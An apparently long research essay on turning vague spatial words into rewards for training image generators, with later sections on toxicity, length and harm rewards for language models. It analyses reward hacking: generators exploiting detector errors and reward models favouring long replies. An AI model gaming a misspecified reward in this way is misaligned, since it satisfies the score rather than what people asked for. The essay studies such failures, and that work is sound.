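Training can improve a generator's results on the prompts it trains on and worsen them on others. Tang and colleagues tested a version of the generator Flux.1-dev trained on GenEval's reward. On TIIF-Bench, which has short and long versions of its prompts, the score for basic relations rose from 0.77 to 0.85 on short prompts but fell from 0.76 to 0.58 on long ones. On another benchmark, UniGenBench++, the score for two-dimensional layout fell from 0.77 to 0.73 on short prompts and from 0.82 to 0.45 on long ones.

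Part of the decline has little to do with spatial words. In Tang and colleagues' examples, the trained model leaves objects such as candles and a tent out of images drawn from long descriptions. On a third benchmark, its score for drawing the requested things fell from 87 to 72 out of 100.

In *Getting Space Right*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. After GenEval training with Flow-GRPO, the model's average over seven benchmark scores fell from 78.4 to 51.9. Two other training algorithms produced smaller falls, to 59.1 and 65.4. BAGEL, another generator, fell only from 83.2 to 77.5 with Flow-GRPO, so the size of the drop depends on both the model and the algorithm.

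The size of these falls is hard to reconcile with the original results. Tan and colleagues report that ImageReward fell from 0.74 to −1.32, whereas Liu and colleagues saw it rise from 0.87 to 1.03 with the same base model, algorithm and type of reward. They used different test prompts, but the gap is so large that the training settings probably differed too. Both groups that found a decline were comparing GenEval with their own reward models, so they had little reason to tune the GenEval version carefully. The finding that training worsens results on long prompts is more reliable than any particular figure.

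It is also unclear how much of the decline the rule causes. A generator trained only on phrases like "a photo of a bench left of a bear" might get worse at following long prompts even if the reward were perfect. When Tan and colleagues used GenEval 2 instead, the average rose to 81.2, but GenEval 2 changes both the prompts and the scoring. Training on the same short prompts with human judgments as the reward would separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the prompts.

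### Exploiting the detector's mistakes

Training can also go wrong on the prompts it uses. A generator may exploit the detector's mistakes, settle on one stereotyped layout, or satisfy the rule in cases where people would not use the word. Better detectors would help with only the first problem.

Hong and colleagues looked for such problems by training two sizes of the generator Janus-Pro on the prompts from T2I-R1 for about 3,000 steps. They tried three rewards separately: the GroundingDINO detector, a model of human preferences, and a model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt. They also combined the detector with the preference model.

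When training used only the detector's reward, that reward rose while automatic measures of visual quality fell. Across the different rewards, the pictures also had structural faults, including misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and a human body merged with a bear's head.

The detector reward does little to prevent these faults. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each a clean and a faulty picture for the same prompt. The detector reward was higher for the clean picture in 46 pairs, higher for the faulty one in 13, and tied in 143. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", both pictures got the maximum reward. When two pictures in a group tie, GRPO reinforces or discourages them equally, so the detector reward usually doesn't train the generator to avoid the fault.

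But the evidence that detector rewards cause the faults is weaker than the evidence that they fail to remove them. The faults appeared with every reward, including the preference model, which uses no detector. On WISE, a benchmark scored by GPT-4o, training on the detector alone raised the smaller model's realism from 0.36 to 0.41 and lowered the larger model's from 0.55 to 0.52.

Combining the detector with the preference model helped only partly. The faults became less common when Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward, a vision-language model whose instructions they had tuned on about 200 labelled pictures to recognise such faults. Realism on WISE rose from 0.41 with the detector alone to 0.56 for the smaller model, and from 0.52 to 0.63 for the larger one. Scores for matching the prompt also improved slightly.

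Tang and colleagues saw maps and jackets floating in mid-air after GenEval training and blame the detector-based reward. The detector may have correctly found a jacket in the right position, but the rule doesn't require anything to hold it up.

In one comparison, Bhatnagar set single pictures from the trained generator against the untrained generator's best of 16, as picked by a vision-language model. The trained generator led by 5.5 percentage points according to people and by almost twice as much according to a detector-based judge, which missed more of the untrained generator's correct pictures than the trained one's. Training seems to have made objects easier to detect, even for a detector not used in training, and this inflates the measured gain without making the pictures wrong.

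### Settling on one layout

A pass-or-fail rule gives every passing picture the same reward, but training can still favour some layouts because a generator doesn't control positions exactly. Suppose the limit for "next to" is 200 pixels between centres, and the generator's distances vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 30 pixels. With a mean of 190 pixels, 63% of its pictures pass, compared with 98% at a mean of 140. Training therefore moves the typical layout away from the limit, to where nearly every picture passes.

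That region may not contain the best examples of the word. Under a centre-distance rule, the safest distance is zero, with the cup in front of the plate or on top of it, as long as the detector still finds both. A detector that misjudges partly hidden objects, as Tang and colleagues observed with GenEval, instead favours objects that are fully visible and separate. Together, the rule and the detector would favour a small gap between two fully visible objects, which is a good example of "next to" but only one of the arrangements that people accept.

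The evidence that this happens is indirect. Hong and colleagues report simpler, object-centred scenes, which are consistent with it, but they did not measure where the objects were. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a very small network had to learn to produce points from several high-reward clusters. The reward failed to rise when the penalty for drifting was strong, and the network stopped producing points from some clusters when the penalty was weak. Limited sampling can therefore reduce variety even where the ideal formula would preserve it. It is not known whether the same happens to layouts in a large image generator.

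A developer could check this by generating many pictures for each prompt before and after training and comparing how much the distances and directions between the objects vary. Bhatnagar has already generated some of these pictures for direction words, with at least 32 per prompt from both the untrained and the trained model, using the same starting noise.

### Passing the rule where the word does not fit

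For direction words, training on GenEval's rule seems to produce few pictures that pass but show the wrong relation. People accepted 92% of the trained model's pictures for position prompts. In a separate check of 50 pictures that both of Bhatnagar's automatic judges had passed, all 50 were correct. The labellers followed written rules, so they may have agreed with GenEval more often than people using the words in their ordinary sense would. GenEval also requires a minimum offset between the objects, which excludes many doubtful cases. VISOR has no such requirement, so training on its rule would probably give worse results.

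Nobody appears to have measured this outcome for "near", "next to" or "beside". GenEval's prompts don't include these words, and Rigo and colleagues used only geometric rules to score their generators' pictures for "next".

After GenEval training, the model from Liu and colleagues raised its score for two-dimensional relations on T2I-CompBench++ from 0.29 to 0.54. Three of the seven phrases in that category concern proximity, but the result does not isolate them. If all seven are equally common, a rise of about 0.45 on the direction prompts alone would account for the whole gain, so the score for proximity words may not have changed. Even if it did rise, the shared distance test would not show whether people found the words more fitting.

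As described in earlier sections, a centre-distance rule wrongly passes two people who stand side by side in the picture but 6 metres apart in depth, and two students with a third between them. According to the formula, training should make such pictures more common, but only at the same rate as correct ones. Their share of the passing pictures before training is therefore a useful warning of their share afterwards.

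A developer can measure the difference between rule and meaning with a small survey before training. For each phrase, the developer shows people 100 of the untrained generator's pictures that pass the rule and asks whether the phrase fits. If people reject 20 of the 100, the developer should expect them to reject about a fifth of the trained model's passing pictures too, give or take 8 percentage points because of the sample size. If people rejected a much larger share after training, the generator would have moved towards pictures that satisfy the rule but don't fit the phrase.

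## Rewards that keep gradation, context or doubt

If a survey before training shows that people reject many of the pictures a rule passes, a better detector may not help, and the developer has to change the rule. Researchers have tried graded scores, checkers that can decline to answer, and trained judges, some of which use a detector's measurements. Each fixes a different mismatch. None uses data on where people stop accepting "near" or "next to", though a developer could collect such data and build a reward from it.

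### A graded score for direction

The score that Rezaei and colleagues tested against the centre-based rules depends on a probability. Let *X* be the horizontal position of a random point of object A, and *Y* that of a random point of object B. The probability that *X* is greater than *Y*, which statisticians call the probability of superiority, measures how far A lies to the right of B. The score for "A is to the right of B" subtracts the probability of the opposite order and replaces negative results with 0:

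$$S = \max\big(0,\; P(X>Y) - P(X<Y)\big).$$

For "above" the program uses vertical positions, and for "in front of" it uses estimated depth.

Suppose A and B are rectangles 100 pixels wide and A's centre is *d* pixels to the right of B's. For *d* up to 100, the score is $1-(1-d/100)^2$. It is 0 when the centres line up, 0.36 at 20 pixels, 0.75 at 50 and 1 from 100 pixels on. VISOR's rule gives the full score for any offset to the right. A dog in front of the middle of a spreading tree scores close to 0, because about as much of the tree lies to its left as to its right. This explains much of the score's better agreement with human labels.

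However, the score varies only while the objects overlap horizontally. Once one object is entirely to the right of the other, the score stays at 1. Gapp's students also rated "right of" about equally at every distance, but their ratings fell as the angle from the horizontal grew, and the score doesn't depend on that angle. If A is just clear of B horizontally but its centre is 500 pixels higher, the direction from B's centre to A's is 79 degrees above the horizontal. At that angle, Gapp's line gives a rating of about 0.13, but the score is 1. Surrounding objects, viewpoint and function don't affect the score either.

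Rezaei and colleagues use the score to steer a generator without retraining it. While the generator removes noise from a picture, its cross-attention maps show how strongly it links each word of the prompt to each region. The program treats the maps for "cup" and "plate" as rough outlines, calculates the probability of superiority and adjusts the unfinished picture $z_t$ to raise it:

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - \alpha_t \nabla_{z_t} L, \qquad L = -\,\mathrm{PoS}^2.$$

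Here PoS is the probability that the objects are in the requested order, and $\alpha_t$ is the size of the adjustment. With SDXL, the program makes this adjustment in the first ten steps, which adds less than 20% to the running time.

On 5,000 VISOR prompts, the share of SDXL's pictures that contained both objects in the right relation rose from 45% to 75%. Among pictures in which the detector found both objects, the share with the right relation rose from 68% to 97%. These figures depend on VISOR's lenient rule, so people might see a different gain. Standard measures of picture quality became slightly worse, a measure of variety improved slightly, and overly strong adjustments distorted the pictures.

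The simpler alternative is to generate several pictures and keep the one with the highest score. When SDXL generated 16 pictures for each of 100 prompts, 93% of the chosen pictures passed a check that compared box centres, up from 43% for single pictures. Selection and steering leave the generator unchanged, so a mistake in the score affects only the pictures made using that score.

A developer who trains on the score should probably keep its negative values. Otherwise a cup slightly on the wrong side of the plate and a cup far on the wrong side both get 0, and GRPO can't favour the better of the two.

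### Extending the score to distance

To include distance, Rezaei and colleagues require the points to be more than *c* apart, and add up the results for all four directions:

$$D = \sum_{v} P(X_v > Y_v + c), \qquad v \in \{\text{right, left, up, down}\}.$$

A high *D* means "far" and a low *D* means "close". The distance *c* can be fixed or depend on the objects' sizes, which would allow two elephants a wider gap than two mice. Steering a generator with *D* moved the objects' centres closer together for "close" and, on average, 28 pixels further apart for "far".

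The sum is a crude measure of distance. Suppose *c* is 50 pixels and the objects are tiny. A cup 60 pixels to the right of the plate and 60 pixels above it scores 2, because it exceeds the limit in two directions. A cup 500 pixels to the right at the same height scores 1, so it counts as closer. A reward for "near" could avoid this by using the straight-line distance between random points, but its designer would still have to choose *c*, and the formula doesn't show how.

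### Letting the checker abstain

*SpatialBench-UC* keeps the comparison of centres but allows a third verdict, "undecidable". Its checker divides the offset between the centres by the width or height of the picture and abstains if the result is at most 0.1, which means an offset of up to 51 pixels in a picture 512 pixels wide. It also abstains if the detector finds no box for an object, if it finds several candidates with similar confidence or, for "left" and "right", if the boxes overlap too much.

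The benchmark has 200 prompts for four direction words. Three generators produced four pictures for each prompt, and two of them, BoxDiff and GLIGEN, also received boxes marking where to put the objects. Coverage is the share of pictures for which the checker returned a verdict.

| Generator | Passed | Coverage | Undecided: object missing | Undecided: several candidates | Undecided: near the threshold |
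|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 11.8% | 23.8% | 56.0% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| The same with BoxDiff | 40.4% | 42.5% | 45.8% | 7.9% | 3.1% |
| GLIGEN | 51.6% | 52.0% | 38.3% | 9.6% | 0.1% |

The plain generator passes 11.8% of the time if undecided pictures count as failures and 49.5% if they are excluded. Most of these pictures are undecided because the detector found no box for one of the objects, which has little to do with vagueness. Either the generator left the object out or the detector missed it.

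The width of the borderline zone is also uncertain. One annotator labelled 200 pictures, and the margin of 0.1 came from a search over settings that aimed mainly to avoid wrong passes. That was the widest margin in the search, so a wider one might have done better. The margin is a share of the picture, so cropping also changes it.

A benchmark can report how often its checker abstains, but a training program has to give each undecided picture a reward. A reward of 0.5, halfway between a failure and a pass, seems fair and works reasonably well for borderline cases. If four of eight pictures pass, two fail and two are near the threshold, GRPO gives the borderline pictures an advantage of −0.30, compared with +0.90 for a pass and −1.51 for a failure.

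Giving half marks to pictures with missing objects is harmful. Suppose a prompt is so hard that none of eight pictures passes. Six show the cup on the wrong side of the plate, and two have no plate. The two without a plate get half marks and an advantage of +1.73, while the other six get −0.58 each, so training would teach the generator to leave out the plate.

The reward should therefore depend on why the checker abstained. A picture with a missing object should get no more reward than one with both objects in the wrong places. Near the threshold, the best reward is an estimate of how many people would accept the picture. When there are several candidate objects, the program can leave the picture out of the update. *VeriLogic* (2026), which trains language models on logical reasoning, similarly gives no reward for lines of reasoning that its software can't parse, and masks them out. But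 a generator could then avoid failing verdicts by drawing several cups, so the reward also needs a deduction for extra copies.

Partial credit also makes progress harder to interpret. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives partial credit to programs that build but fail verification, and warns that its reward curves therefore don't measure verified correctness alone. An image generator's average reward can similarly rise because abstentions replace failures, so a developer should track passes, failures and each kind of abstention separately.

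### Judges trained on pairs

A trained judge doesn't need an explicit geometric rule. Tang and colleagues trained one, SpatialScore, on 80,000 pairs of pictures. GPT-5 wrote prompts with several objects, such as a stove with a frying pan on the left burner and a kettle on the right. GPT-5 then changed one or more of the relations, for example by swapping the pan and the kettle. The same image generator made a picture from each version, and human reviewers discarded pairs in which the first picture didn't match the original prompt or the second had nearly the same layout as the first.

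The judge is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that gives each picture a score *s* for the original prompt. Training adjusts it so that the correct picture *w* scores higher than the altered one *l*, using the formula

$$P(w \text{ preferred to } l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_w-s_l)}}.$$

On 365 new pairs, SpatialScore picked the correct picture 95.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89.0% for GPT-5. Its lead over Gemini is only two or three pairs. A more informative comparison is with the same vision-language model before training, which scored 60.2%.

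Tang and colleagues then used SpatialScore as the reward for training the generator Flux.1-dev. The generator's score for two-dimensional layout on UniGenBench++ rose from 0.77 to 0.88 with short prompts and from 0.82 to 0.89 with long ones. Its GenEval position score rose from 0.19 to 0.37. Training on GenEval's own rule can bring the position score close to 1, but it caused a large fall in the layout score with long prompts.

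These results provide little evidence about borderline cases. The pan and the kettle are either on the right burners or swapped, and the reviewers removed the pairs that differed only slightly. Suppose every training pair for "next to" showed a cup 20 pixels from the plate and a cup 600 pixels away. A score that drops suddenly at 50 pixels and one that declines gradually with distance would both put each pair in the right order. The formula can't distinguish the two scores, and neither can a test on more pairs of the same kind. The examples Tang and colleagues print concern direction, order and alignment, and none uses "near", "next to" or "beside".

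SpatialScore may still rank borderline pictures sensibly, because its underlying model had already been trained on many pictures and texts. It also produces a spread for each score, but a wide spread does not necessarily mean that people would disagree, because the clear pairs it learned from included no examples of doubt.

Closer pairs would help if many people judged each one. If 60% prefer the first picture, the formula fits best when that picture's score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. However, preferences show only which picture is the better example. Two pictures of a cup and a plate might both be good examples of "next to", or both bad ones, so people also need to say whether the phrase applies.

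### Detectors combined with reasoning

*SpatialReward* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the detectors but leaves the final judgement to a vision-language model. A language model first breaks the prompt into objects, attributes and relations, including things that should not appear. Specialised programs then check the objects' presence, number, colour, orientation and depth order, and read any text in the picture. The vision-language model receives the detectors' bounding boxes and the results of these checks, reasons step by step about each relation, and gives a score.

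Some spatial relations depend on more than position. A cup standing on a table and one floating just above it can have almost the same bounding box, and Zhou and colleagues give "on" and "above" as words that simple geometric rules struggle to separate. They also use a detector for orientation. A rule would need to use the direction a chair faces to determine what is on the chair's own left.

The researchers removed one part at a time to see which parts mattered. The table shows the resulting accuracy, in per cent, on three benchmarks. They created one of these, SpatRelBench, which covers orientation, depth and the placement of text.

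| Reward | GenEval | SpatRelBench | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95.2 | 37.1 | 50.1 |
| Without penalties for unwanted content | 90.5 | 25.9 | 45.9 |
| Without the specialised detectors | 70.3 | 21.6 | 39.2 |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 94.2 | 27.9 | 47.5 |

The detectors contribute most. Without them, the model scores close to the untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which gets 67 on GenEval and 23 on SpatRelBench. Reasoning adds only one point on GenEval, where comparing bounding boxes is usually enough, but nine on SpatRelBench. The exact figures are less certain, because the paper's main results give the complete reward 42 on SpatRelBench instead of 37. SpatRelBench also scores images with specialised detectors, which may favour a reward built from similar tools.

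SpatialReward matched people's labels of spatial correctness on 79% of 500 pictures, five percentage points more than the next best reward model.

Tan and colleagues built SpatialCritic, a judge that compares two pictures for the same prompt and selects which measurements to make. It splits the prompt into simple claims and marks those it can't check by visual inspection alone. It then calls tools to find objects, outline them or estimate their depth and orientation, and combines the results into a verdict. They trained it with reinforcement learning on 4,389 pairs and tested it on 5,572. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%.

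| Kind of pair | Model alone | With tools | With tools and training | SpatialScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional position | 48.1 | 79.7 | 81.0 | 86.1 |
| Depth | 58.3 | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.9 |
| Orientation | 67.4 | 82.6 | 85.9 | 84.8 |
| Distance | 79.5 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 92.3 |
| All 13 kinds | 84.9 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 87.5 |

The tools make a far bigger difference than the training, especially for position, where the model alone was no better than chance. The tools may matter less as models improve. A larger version of the same model scored 93.7% without tools, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.7%.

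For distance, SpatialCritic did no better than SpatialScore. The distance percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 pairs, so the difference between the two would be a single pair. In a more relevant test, SpatialCritic chose the best of several pictures for each prompt. Proximity scores rose from 68.9% to 73.1%, although another vision-language model did the scoring.

Tan and colleagues used SpatialCritic to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which raised the generator's average over seven benchmark scores from 78.4 to 81.9. The average reached 83.9 when they taught simple skills, such as counting, before combinations of them. Training on GenEval 2 with a different algorithm had reached 82.3, so a better judge alone did not guarantee a better generator. In the same comparison, training with SpatialReward lowered the average slightly to 77.4, mostly because the score for two-dimensional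 layout fell, though Zhou and colleagues had reported gains from training the same generator.

SpatialCritic's training also discourages the critic from expressing doubt. Tan and colleagues built the pairs from unambiguous prompts and gave the critic a reward of 1 for a correct choice, −1 for a wrong one and −1.5 for an invalid answer. *VeriCUA* (2026), which trains a judge for programs that operate graphical interfaces, likewise gives unresolved answers the lowest reward. This is reasonable when every question has an answer, but it encourages guessing on borderline pictures. Under Tan and colleagues' scheme, a random choice averages 0, which is better than the −1.5 for an invalid answer.

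A judge could learn to abstain if "borderline" were a valid answer with its own reward. If a correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a judge that is right with probability *p* earns 2*p* − 1 on average. A reward of 0.6 for "borderline" would therefore make abstaining the better choice whenever *p* is below 0.8. The training data would also need some pairs with definite answers, and abstaining on those would have to earn less so that the judge doesn't learn to skip them.

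### A reward fitted to human ratings

A more direct approach is to measure how people use a word and base the generator's reward on the results. Platonov and colleagues did the measuring part, fitting their models of "near" and "next to" to people's annotations of virtual rooms. To build a reward, the developer would show people scenes that vary in distance, object size and surroundings, and ask whether the word fits. The 84 scenes proposed earlier for a direct test of the rules could also be used for this. If 40 participants per word judged every scene, the developer would have 3,360 yes-or-no answers for each word.

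The developer then fits a formula that predicts the probability that a speaker accepts the word, and uses this probability as the reward. For "a cup next to a plate", the result might look like this, with invented numbers:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 4 - 2.5\,g - 1.5\,r - 3\,b.$$

The gap *g* is the distance between the outlines divided by the objects' mean width. The value of *r* is 1 if another cup is closer to the plate and 0 otherwise, and *b* is 1 if something stands between the cup and the plate. The table compares the formula with a rule that passes every gap below 1.5 mean widths, using five pictures in which the mean width is 110 pixels. It also gives the advantage each picture would get in GRPO.

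| Picture | Gap | Probability of acceptance | Advantage | Rule's score | Advantage under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cup close to the plate | 22 pixels | 0.97 | +1.32 | 1 | +0.50 |
| B: cup further away | 110 pixels | 0.82 | +0.87 | 1 | +0.50 |
| C: as B, with a second cup closer on the other side | 110 pixels | 0.50 | −0.06 | 1 | +0.50 |
| D: cup much further away | 220 pixels | 0.27 | −0.74 | 0 | −2.00 |
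| E: as B, with a second cup in between | 110 pixels | 0.05 | −1.39 | 1 | +0.50 |

The rule reinforces picture E as strongly as picture A, although only one person in twenty would accept E. The fitted reward discourages E most and hardly changes the probability of C. "Near" would have its own formula. With a gap coefficient of 1 instead of 2.5, picture D would score 0.88 for "near" and 0.27 for "next to", so training would encourage the generator to distinguish the two.

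A fitted formula can still be wrong for scenes unlike those people rated. When the cup stands on the plate, the gap is 0 and the formula gives 0.98, although most people would say "on". If no rated scene showed overlapping objects, the data would not correct this error, and training would quickly push the model toward such pictures. The developer should include overlapping objects in the rated scenes and also ask people about the trained model's pictures. If the formula gives a set of pictures about 0.7, about 70% of people should accept them. If far fewer do, the developer should add the new answers to the data before training continues.

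The formula also can't correct the depth errors caused by measuring the gap between flat boxes. Exact 3D scenes are good for fitting the formula, but the reward has to work with a detector's boxes and estimated depths, so the developer should also check it on generated pictures.

### The best example or the whole range

Picture A scores higher than picture B, but most people accept both. A reward equal to the probability of acceptance pushes the generator towards the best example and may make its pictures more alike. The strength of this effect depends on the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the formula for ideal training that He and colleagues use, a weak penalty (β = 0.05) multiplies the ratio of A to B by about 21, while a stronger one (β = 0.5) multiplies it by only 1.4.

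The same formula shows how to keep the range. If the reward is β times the logarithm of the probability of acceptance, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the ideal model is

$$p^*(x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,P(\text{accept} \mid x).$$

Each picture's original frequency is multiplied by the share of speakers who accept it. The ratio of A to B then rises by a factor of only 1.2, and picture E almost disappears. A developer would get the same mix of pictures by drawing them from the untrained model, showing each to a random speaker and keeping the accepted ones.

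GRPO doesn't reproduce this result exactly, because it magnifies small differences in reward within a group, such as 0.97 versus 0.95. A simple remedy is to give full marks to every picture that at least 90% of people would accept, and to score the rest by their estimated probability of acceptance. Good pictures then tie, so the reward doesn't favor one good layout over another.

The right target depends on how people use the generator. A typical scene suits someone who wants one illustration of "a cup next to a plate". Someone who asks for eight versions probably wants them to differ, and a long prompt may leave room only for a less typical arrangement. For a general-purpose generator, giving every clearly acceptable picture full reward seems the better default, because a user can ask for the cup to be closer.

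### When raters disagree

An acceptance rate of 50% may mean that speakers are unsure or that two groups use the word differently. Asking the same people again helps to tell these cases apart. If people are unsure, a middling score is appropriate.

If users fall into two stable groups, an average acceptance rate can hide the fact that one group rejects a picture. Suppose 60% of users belong to the first group. One picture is acceptable to 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, and another is acceptable to 65% of both. The averages are 0.66 and 0.65, so a reward based on them is slightly higher for the first picture. A reward equal to the lower of the two groups' rates is 0.30 for the first picture and 0.65 for the second, which strongly favors the second.

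The lower rate suits a generator that can't tell which group a user belongs to, but it may exclude pictures that most users like. It can also lead the generator to avoid scenes the groups would judge differently, for example by drawing chairs only from behind. When the prompt or the user's language indicates which convention applies, the developer can use that group's ratings instead of a compromise.

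## Which mismatches carry over to other vague instructions

Developers of language models also turn vague words into rewards when they train models to write non-toxic replies, concise answers, and advice that helps without doing harm. The rules for "near" and "next to" fail in five ways that could recur in these rewards.

A graded concept becomes pass or fail, so two nearly identical pictures get opposite scores. A standard that depends on context becomes a fixed number, although people judge the same gap differently when a closer object is present. Distinct words share one test, as "near" and "next to" do in T2I-CompBench++. The instrument can't record some information, such as depth or the purpose of an umbrella, so the score omits it. A single verdict replaces the differing judgments of different people.

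Researchers have compared automatic scores for "toxic", "concise" and "harmful" with other judgements. Some of these judgements come from people, but many come from language models, and agreement with a language model is weaker evidence than agreement with a person.

### What the meaning of "tall" predicts

"Tall" is a gradable adjective, which means that things can be tall to different degrees. In one theory that D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, summarise, the word assigns each object a degree of height, and *x* is tall if

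$$\mathrm{height}(x) \ge d_s.$$

The standard $d_s$ depends on context, especially on the comparison class, which is the group of things the speaker compares *x* with. A height of 1.3 metres is tall for a six-year-old and short for an adult. The standard for "near" also varies with context, as Mercury and the houseplant show. Two objects of any size touch when the gap between them is zero, so a rule can use a fixed number for "touching" but not for "near".

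Some adjectives resemble "touching". Rotstein and Winter's *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives* discusses pairs such as "safe" and "dangerous", in which one word describes the lack of something and the other its presence. Something perfectly safe involves no danger, so the scale supplies a standard. "Harmless" and "harmful" seem to be another such pair.

A fixed number should therefore cause the most trouble for "concise" and "detailed", which have no natural end point, and less for "toxic" and "harmful". However, a standard of zero harm would be useless in practice, because almost any answer about medicine could hurt someone who misreads it. A developer who wants a useful model has to tolerate some risk, and how much again depends on context. The theory also makes no prediction about missing information.

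### "Toxic": a score for rudeness

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores a text for toxicity, usually from 0 to 1. The best known is Perspective API, made by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, unreasonable or lacking in respect and would probably drive others out of the conversation.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used such classifiers to make a language model less toxic. They removed documents with high Perspective scores from its training data, and the strictest cutoff, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. In a second method, the model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt and stopped at the first one that another classifier scored below 0.01. They also tried steering the model while it wrote. None of these methods is reinforcement learning, but choosing among several outputs likewise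 favours whatever scores well, including toxic text that the classifier misses.

Combining the strictest filter with the second method cut the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt scored above 0.5 from 44% to 1%. At least three annotators then judged each text in samples of 300 per method, and their toxicity ratings fell too, so the improvement was real. But when a strongly detoxified model produced a continuation that Perspective scored above 0.75, the annotators usually disagreed with the score. Of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

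Late in image training, most of the images that the rule still marks as failures are actually correct. The same problem can arise with a toxicity classifier. If it flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones, 91% of the texts it flags are toxic when 10% of the model's texts are toxic. Once training has reduced toxic texts to 0.2% of the model's output, only 15% of the flagged texts are toxic.

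A later paper, *Whispering Experts* (2024), also found a real improvement when people compared continuations from models with and without an internal change meant to reduce toxicity. They judged the changed model's continuation less toxic in 35% of comparisons and more toxic in 14%, and saw no difference in the rest.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, which closes at the end of 2026. The paper's criticisms cover most of the five mismatches. Perspective scores each text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what, so it can't distinguish an insult from a slur that a group has reclaimed. A better classifier of isolated sentences wouldn't help, because the sentence doesn't contain the necessary information. Similarly, the box rule doesn't record which way a chair faces.

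Many researchers also used the toxicity score to measure other things, such as hate speech or political incivility. When one group compared it with human labels of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, the best cutoff gave an F1 score of 0.33. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that were uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that were flagged, and 1 is perfect. Even the best cutoff did poorly, so the main problem was using a toxicity score to measure incivility, not the choice of cutoff.

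Welbl and colleagues treat a score of 0.7 as a 70% probability that a text is toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic. Both can be right, because the probability depends on how common toxic texts are. If 70% of the texts with that score are toxic in the balanced set, the score multiplies the odds of toxicity by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. On a forum where one comment in 20 is toxic, a comment with that score has only about an 11% chance of being toxic. A cutoff of 0.7, which some studies used without explanation, is therefore far stricter in one setting than in another.

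Human judgements of toxicity vary too. The annotators in the 2021 study had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They chose "not sure" in only about 1% of cases, which suggests that people often disagree confidently about toxicity. An average rating hides this disagreement, but a classifier can keep some of it. The second classifier in that study learned from the fraction of annotators who had called each comment toxic, so its score could reflect a split before the cutoff of 0.01 turned it into a yes or a no.

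### "Concise": counting words

"Concise" looks easier to turn into a rule than "near" because a program can count words without error. If a word-count rule misclassifies a text, the error must be in the rule's definition of "concise".

One simple reward takes a score *q* for the quality of a reply and subtracts an amount proportional to its length *l*:

$$R = q - \alpha l.$$

*CoLD* (2025) uses a length penalty in models that score individual steps of mathematical solutions. The penalty has no threshold, so a reply of 101 words scores only slightly less than one of 100.

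The standard is still partly fixed. Suppose *q* runs from 0 to 1 and each word lowers the reward by 0.001. If someone asks how a vaccine works, a full 400-word explanation with a quality of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.5, and so does a sketchy 100-word one with a quality of 0.6. With any higher penalty, the sketchy reply gets the higher reward. But if someone asks for the capital of Australia, the same penalty lowers the reward for a 60-word reply by only 0.05 more than for a 10-word one, although most readers would find the longer reply wordy.

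GRPO corrects part of this, because the other replies to the same prompt act as a comparison class. If all eight replies name the right city and have the same quality score, even a small difference in length pushes the model strongly towards brevity. But if the model pads all eight replies equally, the comparison doesn't penalise the padding. The reward also weighs length against quality in the same way for every question, so a sketchy explanation of vaccines can still beat a full one.

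Counting words also doesn't distinguish "concise" from "short". A long reply with no unnecessary words is more concise than a two-sentence reply that starts by repeating the question. *CoLD* combines its penalty with a trained component because redundant phrasing and wordy transitions can also raise a score in ways a simple count misses.

Length can affect rewards even when nobody writes a rule about it. A reward model is a neural network that learns to predict which replies people prefer, and people tend to rate longer replies higher. The model in effect rewards "detailed" by counting words instead of useful details. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews evidence that models often use more words than necessary even when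 users tell them to be concise.

But the bias doesn't always favour long replies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often five reward models preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentages for concise and verbose correct solutions, before and after a correction for length bias.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
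|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa did much better when the correct solution was verbose, while the other four did better when it was concise. A fixed length penalty would reduce DeBERTa's bias but worsen the others'. After the correction, DeBERTa was right less than half the time on both kinds of solution, so its earlier accuracy on verbose solutions seems to have come from their length. The other four kept their accuracy on concise solutions. On verbose ones, three improved clearly, while Skywork-Llama-8B gained only about two points.

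### "Harmful" and "helpful": written rules and model judges

No program can count harm, so developers describe it in words. A model specification is a long document that states how a model should behave, and another language model can judge whether a reply complies with it. The judge can read the whole conversation, so it has much more context than a toxicity classifier or a box rule.

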